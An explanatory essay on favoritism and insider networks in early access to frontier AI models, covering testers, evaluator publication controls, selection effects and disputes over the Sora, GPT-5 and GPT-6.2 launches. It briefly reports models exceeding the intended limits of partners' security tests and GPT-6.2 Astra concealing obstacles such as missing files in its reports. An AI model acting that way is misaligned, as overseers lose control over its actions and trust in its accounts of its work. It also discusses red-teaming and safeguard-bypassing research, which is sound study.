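# Favoritism and insider networks in early and privileged access to frontier AI models

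## What early access is and what the charge of favoritism claims

Early access to an AI model means using it before its public release. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, routinely grant it in the days or weeks before a launch. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for example, give access to some mixture of journalists, video makers, academics, business customers, testing organizations and government agencies. Privileged access is broader and covers any use of a model, or of information about it, that ordinary users do not get, before or after release. For example, a researcher allowed to inspect a model's inner workings a year after its launch has privileged access but not early access.

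Early access is older than the current products. OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in stages in 2019 and shared it with partners during the rollout. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, describes this as a precedent for today's phased releases.

Critics accuse developers of favoritism, which here means giving people early access because of their sympathy with the company or personal ties to it rather than their competence or need. They also speak of an insider network of people linked to a developer by past employment, funding, friendship or a shared outlook. Early access matters because the people who have it write the first assessments of a new model, and on launch day nobody else has had time to check those assessments.

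### Who gets a model early, and what they get

Commentators typically receive a login to a preview version and agree to an embargo, a promise not to publish about the product before a set time. They get a few days with the model, and the developer gets many reviews at once on launch day.

Selected customers try the model on their own work. The legal software company Harvey, the app builders bolt.new and Lovable, and the online commerce company Shopify had Claude Opus 4.6 in the days before its public release, according to Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026). They tested it on private benchmarks and on bugs that earlier models had failed to fix, and they reported back while Anthropic could still change what it shipped. They also gained a head start in preparing their own products for the new model.

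A trusted tester is an outside person or group whom a developer invites to try an unreleased model. Some are individual specialists. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel of experts to work through biological scenarios they had devised, using a version that refuses no requests, and to score how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI has also taken applications for early access. Its *Early access for safety testing* program, which opened in December 2024, let any safety researcher apply until January 10, 2025.

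Third-party evaluators, organizations outside the developer that test a model and report on it, often get more access than the specialists do. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), evaluators may receive early snapshots of a model, versions with fewer safeguards, and in some cases the written reasoning that the model produces before it answers. Even so, the access is usually shallow. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish black-box access (the tester sends questions and reads answers), grey-box access (the tester also sees some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words) and white-box access (the tester can examine the whole system and retrain it). Evaluators often get only black-box access, for days instead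 of weeks. Apollo Research, a nonprofit evaluator, and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A few evaluators now work inside a developer as embedded assessors, with access close to an employee's, but according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside tests so far have given no view of live internal systems.

Governments are the last group. According to OpenAI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had early access to ChatGPT Agent and used it to learn how the system fit together before attacking the released version to find weaknesses. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to design a more formal, voluntary framework through which developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*,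 Federal Register, 2026). Officials would also help select those partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test. In mid-October the administration had still not published the framework (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026), so outsiders could not tell which models it covers.

### Why developers keep the numbers down

The risk of leaks is the reason for limiting access that developers can defend most easily. Charnock and colleagues list several kinds. A tester with grey-box access may be able to work out a model's size and design from the probabilities it returns. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A malicious tester could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Testing can also go wrong when nobody acts in bad faith. OpenAI (2026) reported in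 August that models had gone beyond the intended limits of two outside partners' security tests, and it announced a review of its rules for such testing.

Each additional tester also takes staff time. Staff have to negotiate terms, set up secure accounts and answer questions, often in the weeks when a company is busiest. Computing capacity is another limit, since testers' queries run on machines that the developer needs for other work, though this can hardly explain excluding one more individual reviewer. Some testers can also give more useful feedback than others. Harvey could bring in experienced lawyers and a ready-made legal benchmark, unlike a random member of the public. Developers have commercial motives too. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, attributed the closed release of frontier models to a mixture of commercial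 concerns and worries about misuse.

Charnock and colleagues believe that developers could probably handle both the security risks and the burden on staff with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and a dedicated liaison. If they are right, developers could give more people early access. But the dispute over favoritism is mostly about who gets it. A developer with good reasons to admit only twenty people still has to choose them, and of the reasons above, only the quality of feedback bears on that choice.

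### Unfair selection and distorted judgment

The charge of favoritism contains two claims that critics often don't distinguish. They are that developers choose unfairly who gets early access, and that these choices distort what the public hears about the models. Either can be true without the other. A company might give a preview to the chief executive's old friend, who then writes an accurate review. That choice is unfair, but it doesn't mislead the public. Or a company might pick the best-qualified evaluators by open competition, then make them sign a contract that lets it remove their findings. The public may then be misled even though the selection was fair.

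The fairness claim is about opportunity. A customer with a head start can win business, a commentator with a preview can win an audience, and an academic can publish first. Exclusion also does harm. Bucknall and Trager reviewed the literature and interviewed AI researchers, and found that some researchers had dropped whole lines of research because they could not get suitable access to the most capable models. Judging whether a selection was fair requires knowing who asked for a place, who got one, by what criteria, and what ties those selected had to the people choosing. RUSI asks much the same questions about access tiers in general: who sets them, by what published criteria, and with what recourse for people who are denied access.

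That information is scarce. Developers decide who gets access, and some do not name their testers; *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives Google DeepMind as an example. A short list of familiar names is also weak evidence of favoritism. Few organizations have the expertise and computing power for rigorous testing, so a developer choosing purely on merit would keep selecting the same ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats this shortage as a concern for independence in its own right.

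The distortion claim requires evidence about the assessments themselves. Proof that a reviewer once worked for the developer supports the fairness claim and gives a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show whether another reviewer would have written a different review. Showing that requires a comparison, and the right comparison depends on how the distortion is supposed to happen.

### Three routes to distortion

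A selection effect is a bias in published opinion that comes from who was chosen, even if everyone chosen is sincere. For example, reviews will tend to be more favorable if a developer invites enthusiasts. One could detect the effect by comparing how invited and uninvited people of similar competence rate the same model under the same conditions, and how they rated earlier models. If the invited group rates the new model higher, by about as much as its past reviews would predict, selection explains the gap. Developers can select a second time when they decide whom to quote. In its account of the Opus 4.6 preview, Anthropic wrote that not all the feedback was glowing, but it printed nearly all praise from testers and no remarks about a particular fault in the model.

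A retention incentive is a tester's motive to soften criticism in order to be invited again. It requires repeated rounds of access, which some testers have had. A Shopify engineer, for example, told Anthropic that one early access period was among the first in which he had no substantial feedback to give. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that researchers complained publicly in 2024 about the fear of losing access. If a tester criticizes a company's models more harshly after leaving its preview list, or more harshly in anonymous reviews than in signed ones, they were probably holding back. Invitation records would also be evidence if they showed critics dropping off the list after bad reviews. Even without such records, the incentive could exist, because testers who merely believe that criticism will lose them the next invitation have the same motive to soften it.

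Information control is a developer's power over the time, tools, facts and publication rights that a tester gets. It can distort the conclusions of even an independent tester. OpenAI's standard terms have required evaluators to get written approval before publishing their work, and have treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says that the review is for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that it never makes payment depend on results. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026) cites two people familiar with negotiations over outside evaluation, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarizes replies in which both companies qualified that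 account. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports and usually removes only secret details. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. That may be sensible, but it gives the most freedom to evaluators who already have a relationship with Anthropic.

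Tools and budgets matter as much as contracts. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the UK institute improved performance on a hacking test by up to 59% when it raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. OpenAI advises evaluators on getting the strongest performance out of its models and asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding tool. Such help can flatter the company in a product review, where a higher score is good publicity. But a higher score on a test of whether a model can help hackers is a warning, so advice that raises it works against the developer's interest in looking safe. There would be evidence of information control if the same testers reached different conclusions once they had the released model, their own tools and no restriction on what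 they could publish, or if their drafts changed materially under the developer's review.

### How friendly invitations move an average: an illustration

The selection effect is the hardest of the three to see from outside. The following calculation uses hypothetical numbers to show how large it can be.

Suppose that a large group of reviewers would give a new model scores averaging 6.5 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1.5 points. The developer ranks the reviewers by how friendly they were to its earlier models and invites the friendlier half. Past friendliness has a correlation of 0.5 with the new score, so a reviewer who was one standard deviation friendlier than average in the past will, on average, score the new model half a standard deviation higher. If friendliness follows a bell curve, the friendlier half lies on average 0.8 standard deviations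 above the middle. The invited reviewers' average therefore exceeds the full group's by about

0.5 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 points.

Launch-day readers see an average score of 7.1 from the invited reviewers, while the uninvited half average 5.9 when they get the model. No reviewer has shaded an opinion, so an inquiry into any one reviewer's honesty would find nothing wrong. If the developer invited only the friendliest tenth, who are about 1.75 standard deviations above the middle, the launch-day average would be 1.3 points higher than the average for all reviewers.

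The 1.2-point gap between the halves would be hard to detect with ten reviewers on each side. Chance alone would typically move the difference by about 0.6 points either way, so a standard statistical test would miss the tilt about half the time. The gap could also arise without bad motives. A developer that invited its heaviest users, without considering friendliness, would produce a similar gap if heavy users tend to like the models more. The distortion claim would then be true, but the fairness claim would be doubtful.

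### What would count against the charge

If a developer invited people back after they reviewed its model harshly, that would be strong evidence against a retention incentive, especially if they had criticized something the company cares about selling. Bad press at a launch is not enough. Wright (2026) reported in *Anthropic Could Be the Real Winner in OpenAI’s Latest Model Release* that early reviews of GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November 2026, were unfavorable. Those reviews are relevant to the charge only if their writers had the model before the public did, and who gets early access to the next model will be more informative.

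Independent agreement between invited and uninvited testers would count against all three routes, since each should produce a gap between the two groups' results. Independence matters because reviewers who get a model a week late have usually read the first reviews and may repeat them. The clearest evidence would be agreement between two groups that scored the same model on the same tasks without seeing each other's results, with the uninvited group free to use its own tools and publish whatever it found.

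## Commentators, video makers and artists who get models before release

Writers and video makers who get a model early publish their verdicts, so outsiders can compare those verdicts with what everyone else found later. Four disputes between November 2024 and November 2026, all about OpenAI, allow some comparison.

### The Sora protest, November 2024

OpenAI first showed Sora, a model that generates videos from written descriptions, in February 2024, then let about 300 artists and other testers use it before release. On November 26, some of them opened it to the public by posting access to its API, the connection through which outside software uses the model, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Goldman (2024) reported the leak that day in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*. In an open letter posted with it, *DEAR CORPORATE AI OVERLORDS*, Elwes, Akten and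 colleagues wrote that OpenAI had promised them roles as early testers, red teamers (people who probe a system for ways to misuse it) and creative partners, but that they had come to believe their real job was "art washing", or telling the world that artists found Sora useful. After three hours, OpenAI temporarily shut off early access for all the artists.

The letter also describes the terms. The artists got free, unlimited use of Sora, and OpenAI got their unpaid bug reports, feedback and experimental work. A competition would select a few artists to have their Sora films screened, for what the signatories called minimal compensation. OpenAI's team had to approve every output before an artist could share it.

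OpenAI replied that hundreds of artists had helped it choose features and safeguards, that taking part was voluntary, and that nobody had to give feedback or use the tool. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about unpaid labor, but it doesn't address the approval rule, which matters more for what the public saw.

The approval rule is a clear case of information control, though some press accounts overstated it. TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers* described the accusation as OpenAI forcing testers to share only positive feedback. The artists' letter complains about OpenAI approving outputs, which a company can do without also approving testers' opinions. But the videos are most of the evidence of how well a video generator works. If a tool produces one usable clip in ten attempts and the company approves only usable clips, viewers will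 never see it fail. Nobody has published a record of what OpenAI turned down, so the size of any distortion is unknown.

There was also a selection effect, which the signatories acknowledged. They wrote that they did not oppose AI in art, and that if they had, "we probably wouldn't have been invited to this program". OpenAI had a good reason to invite willing users, since artists who refuse to use such tools can't test them. But the opinions of 300 willing artists are a poor guide to what artists in general think of Sora.

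The evidence of a retention incentive is weaker. Some signatories stayed anonymous, perhaps because they feared losing access or future work. OpenAI did cut off access after the protest, but the protesters had just made an unreleased product public, and almost any company would have responded the same way. It is also unclear how many other testers shared the grievance. Fewer than twenty artists and collectives signed by name, and C21Media noted that nobody knew how many of the 300 testers supported the leak.

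### GPT-5 on camera, August 2025

About two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it invited five developers to its headquarters: Claire Vo, Theo Browne, Ben Hylak, Shawn Wang (known online as swyx) and Simon Willison. Browne makes videos about programming, and Willison writes a blog about language models. Willison explained the arrangement on launch day in *6 posts tagged “disclosures”*. He had signed a nondisclosure agreement and a waiver allowing OpenAI to use the video. OpenAI gave all five early access and paid them for a couple of hours of their time to try the models in front of a professional film crew. The video appeared on YouTube with the launch.

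The five had therefore become part of the marketing, but they were not equally enthusiastic. In the first of his series of posts on GPT-5, Willison wrote that after two weeks it was his new favorite model and that it "rarely screws up", but that it was no dramatic departure from earlier models. At the end of August he still used GPT-5 every day and thought it was excellent, though he called the release a bit rocky.

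According to Birchtree's *Don't learn the wrong lesson*, a blog post from the week after the launch, Browne loved GPT-5, but many other people hated it, and some of them called him a shill. Browne responded with a video that Birchtree describes as an apology that isn't really one. He said the GPT-5 now on sale was different from the one he had tested.

A week after GPT-5 launched, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) pointed out in *AI #129* that the name covered at least three highly distinct models, two of them for people who paid $20 or $200 a month, and an automatic mode that only occasionally passed a question to a stronger model. The automatic switch also broke for part of the first day, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said made GPT-5 seem much dumber than it was. A developer who had spent two weeks with the stronger versions and a ChatGPT user who typed a question on launch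 day could therefore disagree about GPT-5 even if both described their experience accurately.

Birchtree also suspects that a person who likes a model will come to like it more after getting it early and appearing in its marketing, although Browne said that taking part in the launch had not affected his view. The blogger admits to feeling the same excitement when recording a podcast at a conference. The guess is plausible, and such an effect could shift a sincere person's judgment even without any wish for another invitation. Willison's case is slight evidence against it, because his praise was measured even though he had the same visit, pay and film crew.

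The choice of testers probably did more to make the previews misleading. All five were developers and judged GPT-5 largely as a tool for developers. Much of the anger after the launch came from ordinary ChatGPT users who were used to the older GPT-4o, which OpenAI had withdrawn without warning. Five programmers were unlikely to foresee that complaint, so the selection of testers could have skewed the previews without any favoritism.

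A smaller gap in the testers' knowledge concerned OpenAI's paper on the new method it had used to train GPT-5 to handle risky requests. Willison had to describe the method on launch day without having read the paper, and he told his readers in *GPT-5* that he had not had early access to it.

### "I had access to Sol", July 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI gave its next major model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to trusted partners first (Latent Space, 2026). In July people quarreled on social media over posts by testers announcing that they had had access to Sol. Testers who announce their access make a useful disclosure, but they also tell readers that they are important enough to be invited.

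An OpenAI employee who posts as roon joined the discussion and wrote that many testers think they are expected to give praise in return for access, and that labs must not appear to punish criticism.

This is the most direct evidence of a retention incentive in any of the four disputes. Because it is an admission from inside the company, it is more credible than the same remark from a rival or an excluded reviewer. But it is one employee's impression, with no count of testers. It concerns what testers think, so it doesn't show that anyone changed a review, and a personal post doesn't commit OpenAI to any policy.

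Roon's word "appear" matters because developers change their lists of testers for many reasons, and the people on the lists can only guess at them. In April 2026, for example, Willison disclosed that he had previewed GPT-5.5 and found it fast and effective. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, he wrote that he would say more once he got access. He had praised the earlier model, so nobody would suppose that OpenAI was punishing him. If he had panned it, the same omission would have looked like a reprisal, and other testers might have concluded that criticism would lose them access. A developer could prevent this by publishing its reasons for choosing testers or by deliberately inviting its critics.

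The September launch also made the fairness claim more pressing. ZURB, a design company that publishes a newsletter on AI products, wrote that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to corporate cybersecurity clients and then to influencers, while many paying subscribers saw a waiting screen. Altman apologized for a "messy rollout". Thibault Sottiaux, the head of OpenAI's coding product, offered subscribers an extra usage-limit reset for each day they waited.

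The influencers' early access was worth a lot of money. The team at Latent Space, a publication that Shawn Wang helps run, wrote at launch that it had early access and had used more than 20 billion tokens. OpenAI's launch price for repeated input, the cheapest kind of token, works out at $1 per million, so a paying customer would have spent at least $20,000. The team concluded that Astra belonged to a new class of models that are fully capable AI engineers. In its roundup of reactions, Latent Space wrote that OpenAI and "sympathetic testers" saw a leap, while independent measurers and some researchers thought the gains were large but uneven. It listed Browne in the second group.

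A selection effect would produce that split. The split would also appear if testers who spend weeks on practical projects notice different things from people who run standard tests, so it can't show whether selection is the cause.

### The harsh reviews of GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, with a cheaper model called GPT-6.2 Sol. The company's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented Astra as its new frontier model for the hardest projects, but several of OpenAI's early testers disagreed.

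Matt Shumer, the former chief executive of the writing-software company HyperWrite, called GPT-6.2 basically unusable eight minutes after its launch, according to 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who is usually gentle with new models, found it very unstable and odd, and wrote that it was OpenAI's first frontier release since GPT-4.5 in which he saw no clear progress. Dan Shipper, the founder of the publication Every, complained that GPT-6.2 wrote obscurely and often stopped halfway through coding jobs. He thought it was worse than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The technology analyst Max Weinbach praised it.

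Browne wrote the longest attack, under a title that said he hated the model. 新智元's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), from another Chinese outlet, reported that he also called it the worst model release in OpenAI's history. His main test was a project to rewrite the compiler for TypeScript, a popular programming language, in a faster language called Rust. Astra worked on it for seven days without improving it. It focused on an instruction to make the program smaller and slowed it down by 56%. When Browne told it to forget about size, it spent four more days and changed nothing. While building a video game level for another job, it stopped after two hours to ask him which of two internal file names to use, a question that no human could have answered. Browne eventually scheduled another program to check whether Astra had got stuck.

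Browne also praised Astra as an excellent reviewer of code, world class at 3D work and sometimes truly inventive, and he credited it with a design that would save him $25,000 a month. Astra's failure on the compiler project put it behind Anthropic's Claude Opus, which had finished the job in under two weeks. But the failure was not a decline from earlier OpenAI models, which had used more than $300,000 worth of tokens on the project without real progress.

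OpenAI answered that some reviewers had tested an outdated version. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reported Sottiaux's explanation that the company had made substantial changes in the three or four days before launch. The dates partly support him. Browne's two compiler runs took eleven days in total and he published at launch, so at least the first seven of those days came before the changes. But Sottiaux also accepted that ease of use and creative taste needed work, and Altman wrote on launch day that OpenAI had more to do to make its models "nice to work with".

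In 2025 Browne defended his praise by saying that the model he tested was better than the one the public got. OpenAI answered his criticism in 2026 by saying that the public had received an improved version. A launch-day review can therefore describe a product that nobody can buy, and readers can't check this unless the reviewer gives the version and the dates.

### Whether candor in November refutes the charge

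The reviews of GPT-6.2 Astra refute the simplest form of the charge, that reviewers praise a model in return for early access. They are also evidence against the idea that OpenAI gives early access only to friendly reviewers. Browne had publicly criticized the version of GPT-5 released in 2025 and was among those who doubted GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, yet OpenAI still gave him early access to the next model.

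Selection could still have raised the average a little. A panel that leans toward the company will dislike a model that is frustrating to use, but somewhat less than an unselected panel would. Ruling that out requires a full list of the people OpenAI invited, and no such list is public. The list would have to include those who published nothing, because a tester who dislikes a model but wants to stay on good terms with the company can choose not to write about it.

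The retention incentive is harder to judge, because the people who spoke out had little to lose. Mollick has a professorship and Shipper has a company with paying readers. Browne's article drew more than a million views, and he can review the next model a day late if he has to. Losing an invitation would do far more harm to someone with a small audience that depends on being first. The November reviews could therefore mean that testers in general feel free to criticize, or that only established testers do. Comparing reviews of the same model from large and small accounts could show which is true.

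Audiences can influence reviewers, as invitations can, and they give established testers a reason to be harsh. Being called a shill in 2025 hurt Browne's standing with the audience his income depends on, and a scathing review is a good way to restore that standing. Nothing in his article suggests that he exaggerated for this reason, and he described his tests in detail.

OpenAI had released no successor to GPT-6.2 Astra by early December, so nobody outside the company could tell whether it would still invite Browne, Shumer, Mollick and Shipper to try its next model before release.

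### How the launch-day verdicts held up

The early praise of GPT-5 was partly right. METR, a nonprofit that had also tested the model before release, estimated that GPT-5 could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person two and a quarter hours. That was better than earlier models, though forecasters on two websites had expected a median of about two and three quarter hours. The result fits Willison's view that the model was reliable but not a dramatic leap. It fits more excited verdicts less well, and the public reaction fits them even less. Within about a week of the release, the newsletter Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* treated it as a failure. Birchtree's author, who had no part in the launch, thought GPT-5 was pretty good but kept using a Claude model for code.

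The measurements of GPT-6.2 Astra are mixed. The table gives results collected by GeekPark, by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and by the Chinese outlet ifanr (爱范儿) in *GPT-6.2 Astra 刚发布即遭大量差评，实测后我觉得它有点冤* (2026). Artificial Analysis is a benchmarking company and Epoch AI is a research group. An Elo score is a rating based on head-to-head comparisons. The hallucination rate is how often a model that could not answer a question correctly gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know.

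| Measure | GPT-6.2 Astra | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, general index | 62 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 |
| Artificial Analysis, coding agents | 53 | GPT-6 Astra: 53; Claude Fable 5.2: 58 |
| Artificial Analysis, 3D design (Elo) | 1318 | GPT-6 Astra: 1168; Claude Fable 5.2: 1271 |
| Artificial Analysis, hallucination rate | 59% | GPT-6 Astra: 50%; Gemini 4 Carbon: 11% |
| Epoch AI, open Erdős mathematics problems | 7 of 68 | Previous record: 3 |
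| Ember-0, robot control | 41% | Previous best: 20% |

The verdict "basically unusable" is hard to reconcile with Astra's second place on a general index and its records in mathematics and robotics, but the early reviews' specific points held up well. The testers praised the 3D work, and Astra came first in 3D design. They found no improvement in long coding jobs, and the coding score stayed flat. They complained that they could not trust Astra's reports, and OpenAI's own safety document showed that it concealed obstacles such as missing files in 22% of test cases, up from 11% for its predecessor.

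The groups that tested the model may not have been outsiders, however. GeekPark reported results from Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and the testing company Vals AI within hours of the launch, so some of them probably had early access too.

Mowshowitz's article comes closer to an outside view. Ten days after the launch, he wrote that most feedback was negative, although some people liked the model. These users had the finished version, so the late changes Sottiaux described can't explain all the complaints. But Mowshowitz was summarizing the views of people who chose to comment, many of whom had probably read Browne or Shumer first. Browne had publicly predicted that people would be amazed on the first day and have doubts by the fifth, and that most would drop the model by the fourteenth.

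The two launches together count against a consistent bias toward OpenAI among early testers. The most enthusiastic early testers viewed GPT-5 more favorably than the public did, while the early testers of GPT-6.2 Astra viewed it about as unfavorably as the public did, and less favorably than many benchmark results would suggest. If the invitations alone produced a strong tilt toward OpenAI, it should have appeared both times. But a modest tilt could easily go unnoticed with only two launches and different testers.

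A panel of heavy users can also judge a model too harshly. The ifanr reviewer tested Astra after the bad reviews came out and thought them somewhat unfair, partly because of Astra's low price. The article cites a developer who had Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 build the same scene of a fishing boat among glaciers. Astra took 41 minutes and cost $8.20, while Claude Fable 5.2 took almost two hours and cost $81.10. A tester who gets a preview free may give too little weight to a tenfold difference in cost that matters a great deal to paying users.

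### The case for letting commentators in early

Developers and testers defend these previews by saying that testers find faults while the company can still fix them, and that readers want an informed opinion on the day of release.

The first claim is plausible, though there is little evidence from commentators. OpenAI credited the Sora artists with shaping the product, and it changed GPT-6.2 in the last days before release, after testers had already had serious problems with it. OpenAI has not said which of those changes came from the testers' complaints. Testers need several days to find such problems, because many of the faults in Astra appeared only on jobs that ran for hours or days.

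The second claim is stronger. Without early reviewers, the public would have only the developer's account on launch day, which is always selective. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had chosen its GPT-6.2 graphs to look as good as possible. GeekPark's reporter found in the footnotes that one comparison of long professional tasks left out nine tasks on which Claude Fable 5.2 had switched to a backup model. On the same benchmark, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 77.4%, close to Astra's best of 78.3%, at nearly the same cost. OpenAI included Carbon in the chart but did not mention it in the text. Reviewers who have used the model for two weeks can tell readers whether such figures match their experience.

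However, an informed review on day one would be just as useful from someone who had applied for early access and had no ties to OpenAI. Such a review doesn't require payment, a film crew or the approval of outputs. Those arrangements help promote the launch, and OpenAI could drop them without losing any of the benefits it claims for testing.

### What testers disclose

Some testers have responded to suspicion by disclosing more, and Willison's practice is the most developed in these episodes. In June 2025, before the GPT-5 preview, Willison (2025) added a section to his website listing his sources of income and the companies that sponsor his work. He said he took no payment for writing about particular topics and would announce any change there and in the relevant post. He modeled the section on a similar page by the technology writer Molly White.

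He also describes the terms of individual previews. For GPT-5, he disclosed the contracts he had signed, the payment and the other guests. After Microsoft showed him a coding tool in Seattle, he wrote that it had not paid for his time but had covered his flight, hotel and some dinners. When the chip company Nvidia sent him a computer to review, he told readers that they could consider the article his first sponsored post. He added that Nvidia had set an embargo date but had not asked for any say in what he wrote, and that he would have refused if it had.

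Such details are more useful than the statement "I had early access" alone. They let a reader distinguish a tester who borrowed a login from one who was paid to appear in an advertisement, and they show whether the company could change the text. But whether testers disclose them depends on their conscience and on what their nondisclosure agreements allow. The Sora artists, for example, made their terms public only by breaking with OpenAI.

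Even a scrupulous tester can disclose only their own side of the arrangement. Willison could name the four other developers in the room, but he could not tell his readers whom OpenAI had considered but not invited, or why. Testers could also disclose the dates they used a model and which version they had, which would have settled much of the argument about GPT-6.2. Only the model's developer can provide the full list of people invited and the reasons for inviting them.

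## Academics with early access: a 2023 paper, access programs and a lottery

The best-known research paper about an unreleased model was no easier to check than a commentator's account. In principle, academics with early access should be easier to check, because scientists publish their methods so that other people can repeat the work.

### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", 2023

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, fourteen Microsoft researchers, including Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and Eldan, posted a paper of about 150 pages called *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They had studied an earlier, text-only version of GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it. They concluded that the model could reasonably be viewed as an early, incomplete form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's.

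OpenAI had not given the researchers full details of the training data, so they had to assume that GPT-4 had already seen every standard benchmark. They therefore made up new tasks and judged the answers themselves, much as a psychologist might. They asked for a proof, with every line rhyming, that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and for a drawing of a unicorn in a programming language meant for technical diagrams. They also asked for a Socratic dialogue on the dangers of language models, according to a New York Times report reprinted in the Khaleej Times. Bubeck told the reporter that the model could do many, if not most, of the things he had thought it couldn't.

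Inventing tasks helps guard against memorized answers, but it doesn't show how often the model fails. Readers saw the examples the researchers chose to print. Some tasks were also less novel than they looked. The proof about primes is in many textbooks, so asking for it in rhyme mostly tests whether a model can reword something familiar. The paper also had stronger evidence, including scores on coding problems published after the model's training data ended, and it described failures in arithmetic and planning at length.

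Outsiders could not repeat the experiments because they did not have the same model. OpenAI had trained the public GPT-4 further to avoid harmful content, and Microsoft said the public version was less powerful than the one its researchers had used. Bubeck said in a talk that the unicorn drawings got worse as OpenAI trained the model for safety. An outsider who got a poor unicorn drawing could not tell whether the researchers had printed a lucky result or OpenAI's further training had made the drawings worse.

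Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University called the paper an example of big companies "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches". The psychologist Alison Gopnik doubted that the model's text showed humanlike reasoning, according to OnMSFT's summary of the same report. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, complained more broadly in *Communications of the ACM* that OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size, design or training data, so nobody outside the company could explain the model's successes or predict its failures.

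Bubeck and colleagues had conceded much of this in their introduction, where they wrote that their approach was subjective and informal and might not meet rigorous scientific standards. The concession was honest, but far more people read the paper's title than its introduction. Bubeck and his co-author Peter Lee told the New York Times that they chose the word "sparks" for the title because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination.

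Microsoft's researchers got the model early because their employer had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and was building GPT-4 into its own products. This gave them a conflict of interest, whether or not anyone at OpenAI picked them for their sympathy. The paper can't show whether the conflict affected their verdict, because that would take an unconnected group doing the same tasks on the same version. Later models have gone far beyond GPT-4, which makes the researchers' excitement easier to understand but doesn't settle whether that version deserved the description.

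### The charge against researcher access programs

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) set out the fullest version of the complaint about how companies choose researchers. The paper, by 23 researchers, most of them at American universities, dealt mainly with models already on sale. Anyone could buy an account, but the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of what safety researchers do, such as bypassing a model's safeguards. Researchers could break the rules and risk losing their accounts, or apply to a researcher access program, through which a company gives approved outsiders credits, deeper access or permission to test. Companies therefore had some control over who could study even their public products.

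Longpre and colleagues argued that these programs represent the research community poorly and leave room for "favoritism towards researchers aligned with the company's values". They reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped people get into its programs. Applicants without connections sometimes got no reply, or a rejection without a reason. They also offered an innocent explanation, that companies had assigned few people to a large backlog of applications.

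The evidence for the different parts of this argument varies in strength. The restrictions are documented in public terms of service. The researchers compared the policies of seven companies and found evidence of a way to appeal account penalties at only three: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. They also named one case of retaliation, or something close to it. The artist Reid Southen, one of the 23, had shown that the image generator Midjourney could reproduce copyrighted pictures, and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Longpre and colleagues said they knew of other suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, but they withheld most details to protect the researchers, so readers can't verify those cases.

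The favoritism is inferred, since the observations about connections came from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, and the paper gives no acceptance rates for connected and unconnected applicants. The paper has even less evidence on shared values. It describes a motive that companies have, but no case in which a company turned down a qualified critic and accepted a friendlier researcher. Someone with the application files could test the claim by matching applicants on field, experience and publication record, then checking whether those who had criticized the company got in less often.

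Longpre and colleagues admitted that their sample was skewed because it included people who had gone ahead with safety research but left out those who lacked access or had been too worried to start. Their account therefore probably understates the fear among researchers. On the other hand, several of the 23 had run into these obstacles, and frustrated applicants may mistake slow replies for favoritism.

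### Fear among less connected researchers

The researchers Longpre and colleagues describe mostly feared losing their accounts. A researcher who depends on a model for several projects could lose all of them by testing its safeguards in one. People responded by copying what earlier researchers had got away with, or by picking milder problems, such as testing a model's text when its images might be more offensive. Some shared their findings only with close contacts, who therefore heard about flaws before other researchers did. An insider network can form this way even if no company intends it.

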